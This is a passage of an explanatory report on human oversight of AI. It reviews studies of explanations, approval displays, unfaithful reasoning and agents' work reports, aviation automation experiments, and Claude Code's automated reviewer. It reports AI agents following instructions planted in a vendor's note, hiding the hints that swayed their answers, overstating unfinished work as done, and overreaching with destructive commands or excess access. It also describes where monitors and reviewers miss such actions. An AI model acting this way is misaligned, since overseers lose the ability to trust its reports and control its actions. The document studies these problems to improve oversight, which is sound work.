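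Later medical trials point to other conditions that might help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes a modest improvement in a trial where doctors received patient information in stages. It suggests that gains may be larger when doctors are trained in AI or work through a diagnosis with it. Training is unlikely to be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of it.

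### When an override adds information

The clearest requirement for a good override is that the person knows something the system doesn't. Angelova and colleagues tested this by building one model of how the better judges used the facts available to the algorithm and another for the weaker judges. The two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their model, so they must have gained something from other information, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

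The better and weaker judges had access to the same kinds of extra information, so how they used it mattered. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. Weaker judges were also less willing to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. The hotline workers had the call and the county's records, and they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who started after the tool was introduced would do as well.

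Feedback should help people learn which of their hunches are worth acting on, but bail judges get little of it. A judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done, and when she hears about a crime by someone on release, another judge had usually released him. This may be why experience didn't improve judges' results. The weaker judges seemed to learn the wrong lesson from such cases. After hearing one that involved a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges didn't react this way.

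None of these studies varied how much feedback professionals received, so the evidence that feedback would help is indirect. For example, the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after they saw their earlier results.

People also need enough time to use what they know. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. De-Arteaga and colleagues think having time to look through the records helped the hotline staff. In Los Angeles, the law students had up to ten minutes for each case, while court attorneys average about four minutes for files of around 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have blocked a judgment, but the court had rejected none on the requirements the researchers checked. The students also had a checklist and knew they were in a study, so time may not be the only reason they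 caught more defects.

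## Does showing the AI's reasoning help people catch its mistakes?

Showing an AI's reasoning helps people catch its mistakes if the reasoning makes the answer easier to check. Otherwise, people often become more willing to accept the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

Showing the AI's reasoning is meant to help a person find the faulty step. If the invoice assistant's reasoning includes the step "took the account number from the invoice", the clerk can see that the assistant never compared it with the number on file. But reading the reasoning takes time she could spend checking the account herself, so it helps only if checking with it is quicker than redoing the work.

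An explanation can make checking faster and still not make it worthwhile. In the earlier review example, 2 percent of proposals were bad and each bad one cost $30, so a check that catches every bad proposal is worth 60 cents per proposal on average. That pays for 72 seconds of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. If she needs three minutes to redo the assistant's work, it makes sense for her to skip the check. An explanation makes checking worthwhile if it lets her finish in 30 seconds, but not if it takes two minutes to read.

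### Experiments from before AI agents

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. They ran experiments with an AI about as accurate as its users, in which 1,626 online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

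Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the answer. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time, and the AI was right 84 percent of the time. Accuracy was 89 percent for people who saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent for those who also saw highlights for the AI's chosen answer. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on the other tasks either.

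Bansal and colleagues found that on beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, the explanations didn't make people less accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes there without help. The researchers also tried showing the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

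Highlighted words save little work, because the reader still has to read the review to judge it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether the effort of checking explains such disappointing results. Participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

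In small and medium mazes, the drawn route didn't clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes, which take much longer to solve by hand, it reduced how often they did. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help even in large mazes, because following them was also hard work. When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, as one would expect if they weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

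But few tasks are as easy to check as these mazes. Anyone can see that a line through a wall is a mistake, and the experimenters made sure that the route always revealed the error. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification no matter how the AI explains its answer.

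*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with language models. People accepted wrong answers most often when the explanation was consistent, while visible contradictions made them more cautious. When the model was wrong, people who clicked on a source still answered only 37 percent of questions correctly, compared with 19.5 percent for people shown responses without sources. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The law students in Los Angeles, who could compare the assistant's quotations with the court file, did much better.

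### The format people prefer

People aren't good at judging which kind of explanation will help them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions from GPT-5 in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the solutions. The table shows four of the formats.

| Format | People who liked it best | Planted errors located | Correct solutions wrongly flagged |
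|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 percent | 95.5 percent | 7.7 percent |
| A plan, then its execution | 26 percent | 57.1 percent | 19.2 percent |
| A series of smaller problems | 22 percent | 90.5 percent | 20.8 percent |
| A general template, then its application | 14 percent | 52.2 percent | 17.4 percent |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors. The exact percentages are unreliable, because each person judged each format on only one problem and the mix of problems with planted errors differed between formats. The solutions were also short, averaging fewer than four steps, so a plan had little to organise.

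Long reasoning traces can be hard to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the raw reasoning of the model DeepSeek R1 as harder to interpret and more tiring to read than summaries or explanations of it. Felder and Miller (2025), in *ReTrace*, found that people understood a long trace more accurately, and with less effort, when they explored it as an interactive diagram than when they read it as plain text. But people can understand how a model reached its answer and still not notice that the answer is wrong, as studies of web agents show.

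### Three studies of a web agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent's ordinary trace lists its plan, every action it takes and a summary of each stage, with screenshots.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at the same time and could step in at any time. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. Many of the errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them arrived at the right total. One person ordering pizza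 read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two.

The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written account with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements for the answer with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized the error 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the written account and 65 percent with the checklist. The checklist also took people the longest, about nine minutes per wrong answer. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

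People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But a sensible plan can still lead to a wrong answer if the agent carries out one step badly, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the execution. For example, an agent might sensibly plan to look up the prices on the aquarium's website and add them up, but then make up one of the prices.

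For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it showed the relevant text and screenshot. Each person judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9 percent | 77.1 percent |
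| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 percent) with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from people rejecting fewer right answers.

People recognised wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new display, a medium-sized effect (Hedges' *g* = −0.65), but with so few participants it could be chance. The rise in confidence among people who missed an error was a larger effect (*g* = 0.85), and its 95 percent confidence interval only just excludes zero.

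The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but followed the agent's reasoning, so a requirement got a tick if that reasoning wrongly counted it as met. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Similarly, programmers missed silent defects after running checks that couldn't reveal them.

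Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that participants could use a browser and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. In everyday use, people would probably do this less often and so rely more on the display.

### Why one action can't be judged without its history

A trace can also provide facts that a reviewer needs. For example, one request in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues was to send report.csv to an auditor who was supposed to get only summary totals. While working through supplier invoices, the agent had followed instructions planted in a vendor's note and copied the raw invoice rows into the file.

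If the agent had filled report.csv with totals, the request would look the same and the reviewer should approve it. A reviewer who sees only the request can't tell the two cases apart, however carefully she reads. If she rejects 30 percent of the bad requests, she will also reject 30 percent of the good ones.

Hossain and colleagues compared four displays, including the bare prompt, and showed each one to a different group of 20 people. Each person made 12 decisions, six of them on unsafe requests, for a total of 960 across all four groups. The last two displays contained the same facts, arranged differently.

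| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0 percent | 91.7 percent | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3 percent | 90.0 percent | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier events in time order | 32.5 percent | 87.5 percent | 39 seconds |
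| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2 percent | 85.8 percent | 33 seconds |

In the auditor example, the last display quotes the user's restriction at the top. Just above the buttons, it shows the sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It also shows that the action would send this file to the approved auditor. It doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction. She can also open the recorded events that support the statement.

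Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of reorganising it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the reorganisation reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either display. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

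Approval of harmless actions fell slightly as the displays became more detailed. People wrongly rejected 10 of 120 harmless actions with the bare prompt and 17 of 120 with the most detailed display. The difference could be chance, but if it is real, it would matter in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are much rarer than in this experiment. If one request in a hundred were unsafe and people behaved the same way, switching from the bare prompt to the most detailed display would stop about three more unsafe actions per thousand requests, but also about 58 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile for bank transfers but probably not for routine file edits.

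The more detailed displays also took about twice as long to use as the bare prompt, and people found them more demanding. That may not matter much in a 20-minute session, but someone who sees such a screen dozens of times a day might stop reading it.

### When the stated reasons aren't the real ones

A reviewer who reads every word of an AI's reasoning can still be misled, because the AI wrote it. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it states the factors that produced the answer. They often test this by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it.

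Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. This happened in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. For hints claiming that the model itself had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, the rate was 35.5 percent. These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, and a second method put the overall rate at 82.6 percent.

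Users may see even less than this, because many products show only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. A rough keyword search found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it 93 percent of the time in its reasoning and never in its answer. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. In either case, someone who reads only the answer won't learn what changed it. The AI could also leave out the planted instructions in the vendor's note, and a reviewer would then see only an explanation of why the auditor needs report.csv.

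*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions with no planted hints. One sign was that models gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified each answer with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

An agent can also state a rule and then misapply it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker in a simulator that could check every decision. In 13.9 percent of decisions, an agent misapplied the rule it had stated, almost always by being too cautious. Telling agents to apply the rule mechanically cut this to 6.8 percent. A careful reader could catch this kind of mistake from the trace alone, unlike an unmentioned hint, because the trace contains both the rule and the conclusion.

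OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are already weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

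### Reports of work that the agent didn't do

Agents also give wrong accounts of their actions, which are easier to check than their reasons. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes three records that an agent leaves. The agent writes the plan and the final report, while the log lists the actions it carried out.

An agent's report often doesn't match its log. In tests described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of the reports on these runs were misleading, either because they described the review as complete or because they didn't mention the unread files. A person who approves a contract after reading that "all the attachments have been reviewed" couldn't tell from the report that the agent had skipped one.

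Mistakes in agents' final reports tend to make the work look better than it is. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared such reports with records of what the agents had done. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine described the work as complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The sample is small, but it suggests that reviewers should be more suspicious of reports of success than of reports of failure.

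*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3 percent of the false claims it examined overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent merged code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. The agent had taken every step it reported, so a reviewer who checked only those steps would have agreed that the work was done.

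### A record the agent doesn't write

The consequence display in the approval experiment is based on a separate program's record of each action the agent takes, with its exact details and effects. The program also tracks which files the agent used to make other files. It never reads the agent's description of its own work, so if the agent copies raw rows into report.csv but says the file contains only totals, the record still shows the copying.

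Such a record is less useful when it is incomplete. In a separate test on 120 violations, the monitoring program flagged 107, missed seven and gave an inconclusive result for six. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it caught 69 with a full record but only 51 when parts of the record were missing. People in the approval experiment saw only correct statements of the consequences, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would notice a wrong one. The green ticks in the web-agent study give some reason to worry that people would miss such errors.

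A record of actions also has to include their results. A log entry that shows an agent clicked "add to cart" three times doesn't prove that the cart holds three items. Even a perfect record doesn't show why the agent acted as it did, which matters if someone needs to know whether the agent made an honest mistake or followed instructions hidden in a vendor's note.

The agent's stated reasons can still be useful even if they aren't faithful, as long as they point to something a person can check. Suppose the invoice assistant writes that the new account number matches a letter from the printing firm, and links to the letter. The clerk can open the letter and compare the numbers, and this check works whether or not the letter led the assistant to propose the payment. If the assistant writes only that it has "verified the account", the clerk needs a log of the files it opened to know whether it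 looked at anything besides the invoice.

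## How do the results compare with full automation?

Few studies compare a system that people can override with one that they can't. The closest experiments suggest that more automation improves routine performance, but that people still help when they have information the system lacks. For coding agents, the main alternative to human approval is now an automated reviewer, which catches more dangerous actions than inattentive people do but misses some.

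Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments that compared people using an AI with the AI alone. The experiments didn't compare rules for who acts and who can stop the action, so evidence on those rules has to come from elsewhere, mostly aviation.

### Supervising four aircraft

To isolate the effect of automation, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only how much the computer does. Cummings and Mitchell did this in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft on a mission to destroy a list of targets. Plans changed as new threats appeared, aircraft developed faults and commanders cancelled targets. Everyone completed one quiet session with seven such changes and one busy session with 13.

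Three people worked at each of four levels of support, which correspond to levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 of the ten-level scale. At level 6, the computer announced up to 30 seconds in advance that it would arm or fire a weapon, then did so unless the operator vetoed it. The table adds results from the full report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005).

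| Level | What the computer did | Score in the busy session | Strikes on cancelled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the schedule as text | Middling | Most |
| 2 | Drew the schedule as a timeline | Middling | Fewest (tied) |
| 4 | Also marked busy periods and suggested postponing strikes | Lowest | Fewest (tied) |
| 6 | Drew the timeline, and armed and fired unless vetoed | Highest | More than levels 2 and 4 |

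In the busy session, operators at level 6 scored significantly higher than those at level 4 (*p* = 0.032), but not significantly higher than those at levels 1 and 2. Aircraft at level 6 also spent the least time waiting for attention. In the quiet session, scores did not differ significantly between levels.

The strikes on targets that commanders had cancelled are harder to interpret because there were only eight, seven of them in the busy session, and the differences between levels could easily be chance (*p* = 0.88). Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias at level 6, because these operators had more time to follow events and still let the computer fire on cancelled targets. They conclude that a system that acts unless stopped may be unsuitable for releasing weapons. But operators at level 1, who had to order every shot themselves, made even more of these mistakes. Requiring a person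 to act doesn't ensure that she checks first, especially when she is busy.

The experiment had no fully automatic condition, but it gives some evidence that the power to override was valuable. Operators at level 6 correctly cancelled an action 13 times. Without an operator, the aircraft would presumably have fired each time, because news of a cancelled target arrived as a text message to the operator. Operators used the veto box in only five of those cases. In the other eight, they deleted the target from the flight plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators saw planning as their own job and firing as the computer's.

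The poor results at level 4 show how a recommendation can make things worse. The computer marked periods when several aircraft would need attention at once, including some that were 10 or 15 minutes away and might never happen. Under pressure, operators treated these distant conflicts as just as likely as imminent ones. They kept asking commanders to postpone strikes and neglected the aircraft that needed attention at that moment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to their display.

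### Approval, veto and full automation

The experiment also skipped level 5, at which the system acts only if a person approves. According to Cummings and Mitchell, Ruff and colleagues had tested that arrangement with up to four simulated aircraft in two earlier studies. In the first, published in 2002, operators performed better and understood the situation better when the system needed approval than under manual control or with a system that acted unless stopped. In the second, in 2004, there was no difference. Cummings and Mitchell add that neither study separated automating the flying from automating the mission, so it is hard to say what produced the first result.

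Kenny and Fern's *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories* describes a small NASA experiment that included full automation. Six licensed pilots each flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft four times through the crowded airspace around Los Angeles. A collision-avoidance system sometimes told them to climb or descend. In two flights, the pilot had to enter the new altitude, either by editing the route or with a quicker control. In the third, the computer proposed the change and made it after five seconds unless the pilot rejected it. In the fourth, the computer made the change immediately.

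| | Edit the route | Quicker control | Act unless stopped | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed | 74 percent | 64 percent | 90 percent | All, by design |
| Average response time | 10.8 seconds | 12.2 seconds | 3.5 seconds | No response needed |
| Time pressure (out of 10) | 6.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Pilots of crewed aircraft have five seconds to respond to such an instruction, so both manual methods were too slow on average. The system that acted unless stopped was fast enough. Some of its advantage may come from cases where the computer followed the instruction because the pilot was still deciding when the five seconds ran out.

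Full automation looks best in this table, but the experiment favored it because none of the instructions was deliberately wrong. A pilot who overrode one could only lower the compliance rate. Some pilots departed from an instruction because they didn't expect a collision, and others turned sideways instead of climbing or typed the wrong altitude. An experiment with some faulty instructions could have shown whether pilots also prevented accidents.

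Kenny and Fern argue that pilots should keep the power to override, citing lower workload than under full automation, but their data don't support the workload claim. Pilots rated time pressure slightly higher when they had a veto, and physical effort almost the same (2.2 compared with 2.3). Neither difference was statistically significant. A better argument for the veto would be that collision warnings are sometimes wrong, but the pilot would then have to recognise a wrong warning within five seconds.

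### Routine work and failures

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) examined 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm seemed most likely once a system went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, as every system that makes proposals does.

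Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. Let *q* be the share of cases in which it fails, *g* the gain from extra automation in a routine case, and *ℓ* the extra loss in a failure because people are less prepared. More automation pays if

(1 − *q*) × *g* > *q* × *ℓ*,

that is, if *q* is less than *g* / (*g* + *ℓ*). If the gain is $1 per routine case and the extra loss is $50 per failure, automation must fail in fewer than about 2 percent of cases. A more reliable system can therefore justify more automation even if people get worse at handling its failures.

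Researchers disagree about whether the pattern holds in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning's evidence from pilots and other professionals suggests that it may not, while Wickens, one of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, defends the underlying model. The aircraft experiments, with 12 and six participants, are too small to settle the question. The meta-analysis is probably a better guide for clerks who approve payments than for control room operators, but nobody has shown how well it applies to people who supervise AI agents.

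### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

Until 2026, users of Claude Code could either approve commands one by one or turn off the prompts, which is close to full automation. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a research preview of a third option, auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer.

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans. By November 12, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripts that run without a person present still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law.

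Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, and the company's earlier engineering article describe the process:

1. The user's own rules come first. She can forbid a command, always allow it or always require a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
2. Actions that only read files generally go ahead, and so do most edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later.
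3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and web requests. The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags an action, the reviewer looks again and reasons through the case before it decides.
5. If it still objects, the action doesn't run. The agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.
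6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. If she approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

Auto mode flags exceptions, as Frederick Taylor wanted an assistant to do for managers, but it sends most of them back to the agent rather than to the person. When the reviewer allows an action, auto mode is close to full automation because the agent proceeds without waiting for the user, though she can still interrupt it if she is watching.

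Step 6 also requires someone to be present. In the original design, a run without a user ended when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the action doesn't go ahead, but the agent keeps working.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at spotting overreach when it also saw the agent's messages and command results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the commands, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, a reviewer that can't see command results can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

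Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks attempts to upload code until she lifts the restriction. But the software shortens long conversations and can drop the message that set the limit, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must hold. Approval has to be specific. If a user writes "you can force-push", the agent still may not overwrite a project's shared history unless she also names the branch.

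### What the reviewer gets wrong

Anthropic ran the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions to measure how often it blocks harmless actions, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached to measure how often it misses dangerous ones.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Quick check and second look | 0.4 percent | 17 percent |

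The second look makes the reviewer much less annoying but somewhat less safe. Suppose ten actions in 10,000 overreach. The quick check alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one bad action on average. With the second look, the reviewer would block about 40 harmless actions and miss 1.7 bad ones. Letting through about one more bad action to avoid some 800 needless blocks is worthwhile if that action deletes a test file, but not if it deletes a customer database.

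Even at 0.4 percent, most blocks in this example are mistakes, because the reviewer stops only about eight bad actions. That would be tiresome if every block interrupted a person, but here the agent usually tries another approach.

The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. If those unnoticed cases are harder to spot, the reviewer may miss a larger share of them.

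In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might overwrite the project's history. The reviewer classifies this as destructive but treats the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions to fix the problem, but every rewrite did more harm than good.

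The reviewer caught far more planted dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did. Automated review compared less favourably with people in Yan's experiment, which Anthropic didn't run. A second group there relied on a model to review the agent's actions. Yan's figures imply that the model blocked about 54 percent of the actions that overstepped, compared with about 60 percent for people who approved each action themselves.

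Yan didn't test auto mode, and the six-point gap could be due to chance. The actions also differed, since many of Yan's were unrequested favours, while Anthropic's were clearly dangerous commands. An automated reviewer may be much better than people at noticing danger but no better at judging what a particular user would want.

### Harm in flagged sessions

In its August article, Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For severity, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

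Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had less unrequested harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This evidence comes from real work, but it doesn't show that switching to auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flagged each kind of session. The invented numbers below show how the same result could arise with no difference in safety.

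| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3 percent | 2.4 percent |

In this example, the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, which makes the share with serious harm look smaller. That might happen if auto mode sessions are longer and give the systems more to flag. The systems could instead flag a smaller share of auto mode sessions, in which case the real difference would be larger than the published one.

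Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode wasn't yet the default. Anthropic had told them not to rely on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. If they followed that advice, riskier work stayed under manual approval, where serious accidents would be more common even if auto mode's reviewer prevented none. But people who chose auto mode may have been bolder, or may have given their agents larger tasks with more chances to cause harm.

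Anthropic's comparison includes no sessions with every prompt turned off, so it can't show how either arrangement compares with full automation. A fairer test would add that group, assign users or sessions to a mode at random, and count serious harm across all groups.

Anthropic reports that at business customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it submit about 25 percent more sets of code changes. But those people may have been more productive already, and more changes don't always mean more useful software.

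Two sessions at Anthropic show what the reviewer can prevent. In one, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. The reviewer caught both actions. A careful person could have too, but only by reading the relevant prompt closely, perhaps hours into a session.

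### When a person should still review

Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and he doubts that a reviewer can recognise every harmful instruction. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before it runs the tests. This looks like ordinary preparation, but the download tool could steal data. Willison would rather run agents where they can't reach anything valuable, so that a mistaken approval does little damage, whoever gives it.

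Restricting access also has drawbacks. Anthropic points out that each new task for an isolated agent needs extra configuration, and that giving the agent network access weakens the isolation. An agent that must update a live database can't do so from a sealed environment. Isolation and review work well together, though, because isolation limits the damage from whatever the reviewer misses.

Anthropic's figures show auto mode beating manual review by typical users, but the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. Its engineering article says that auto mode is a big improvement for people who had turned prompts off and arguably a step backward for those who check every action carefully. An automated reviewer that catches 83 percent of bad actions would be worse than a person who catches 95 percent, but much better than one who catches 14 percent.

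Users can choose different arrangements for different actions. A rule that always requires a prompt still applies in auto mode, so a team can let the automated reviewer handle routine commands and still require a person's approval to release software to customers.

### From approving steps to interrupting

Many experienced users had moved away from step-by-step approval before auto mode existed. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, people with around 750 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in over 40 percent of sessions, about twice the share for new users. They also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent). Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently and that good oversight requires being able to step in when it matters, not approving every action.

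That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of attention than it seems. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but once she turns the prompts off, she has to interrupt to make the same correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up after ten. The Decoder notes that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted.

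Many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to add technical context or correct the agent in 32 percent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. Others had enough help to continue on their own or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32 percent figure also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in about 3 percent of turns. The study can't show how many turns needed a correction.

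The time people have to override an agent varies widely. A typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch an agent for 45 minutes. Some companies now run agents overnight and review the finished work in the morning. This review can catch bad code, but it comes too late to prevent an agent from deleting something during the night.

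Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In about a third of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval. These questions can involve a person at a useful moment if the agent recognises its own uncertainty. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking, so it may remove some helpful interruptions along with the tedious ones.

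In Anthropic's internal data, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models probably explain much of this, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction. The figures therefore don't show that intervening less improved the results.

*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a survey of 448 developers, also found that those with more AI experience were more willing to delegate and accepted less oversight. Years of software experience made no detectable difference. Developers were less willing to delegate tasks they identified with. The survey can't show whether experience teaches people when delegation is safe or whether people who like to delegate use AI more.

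### Agents that work with nobody watching

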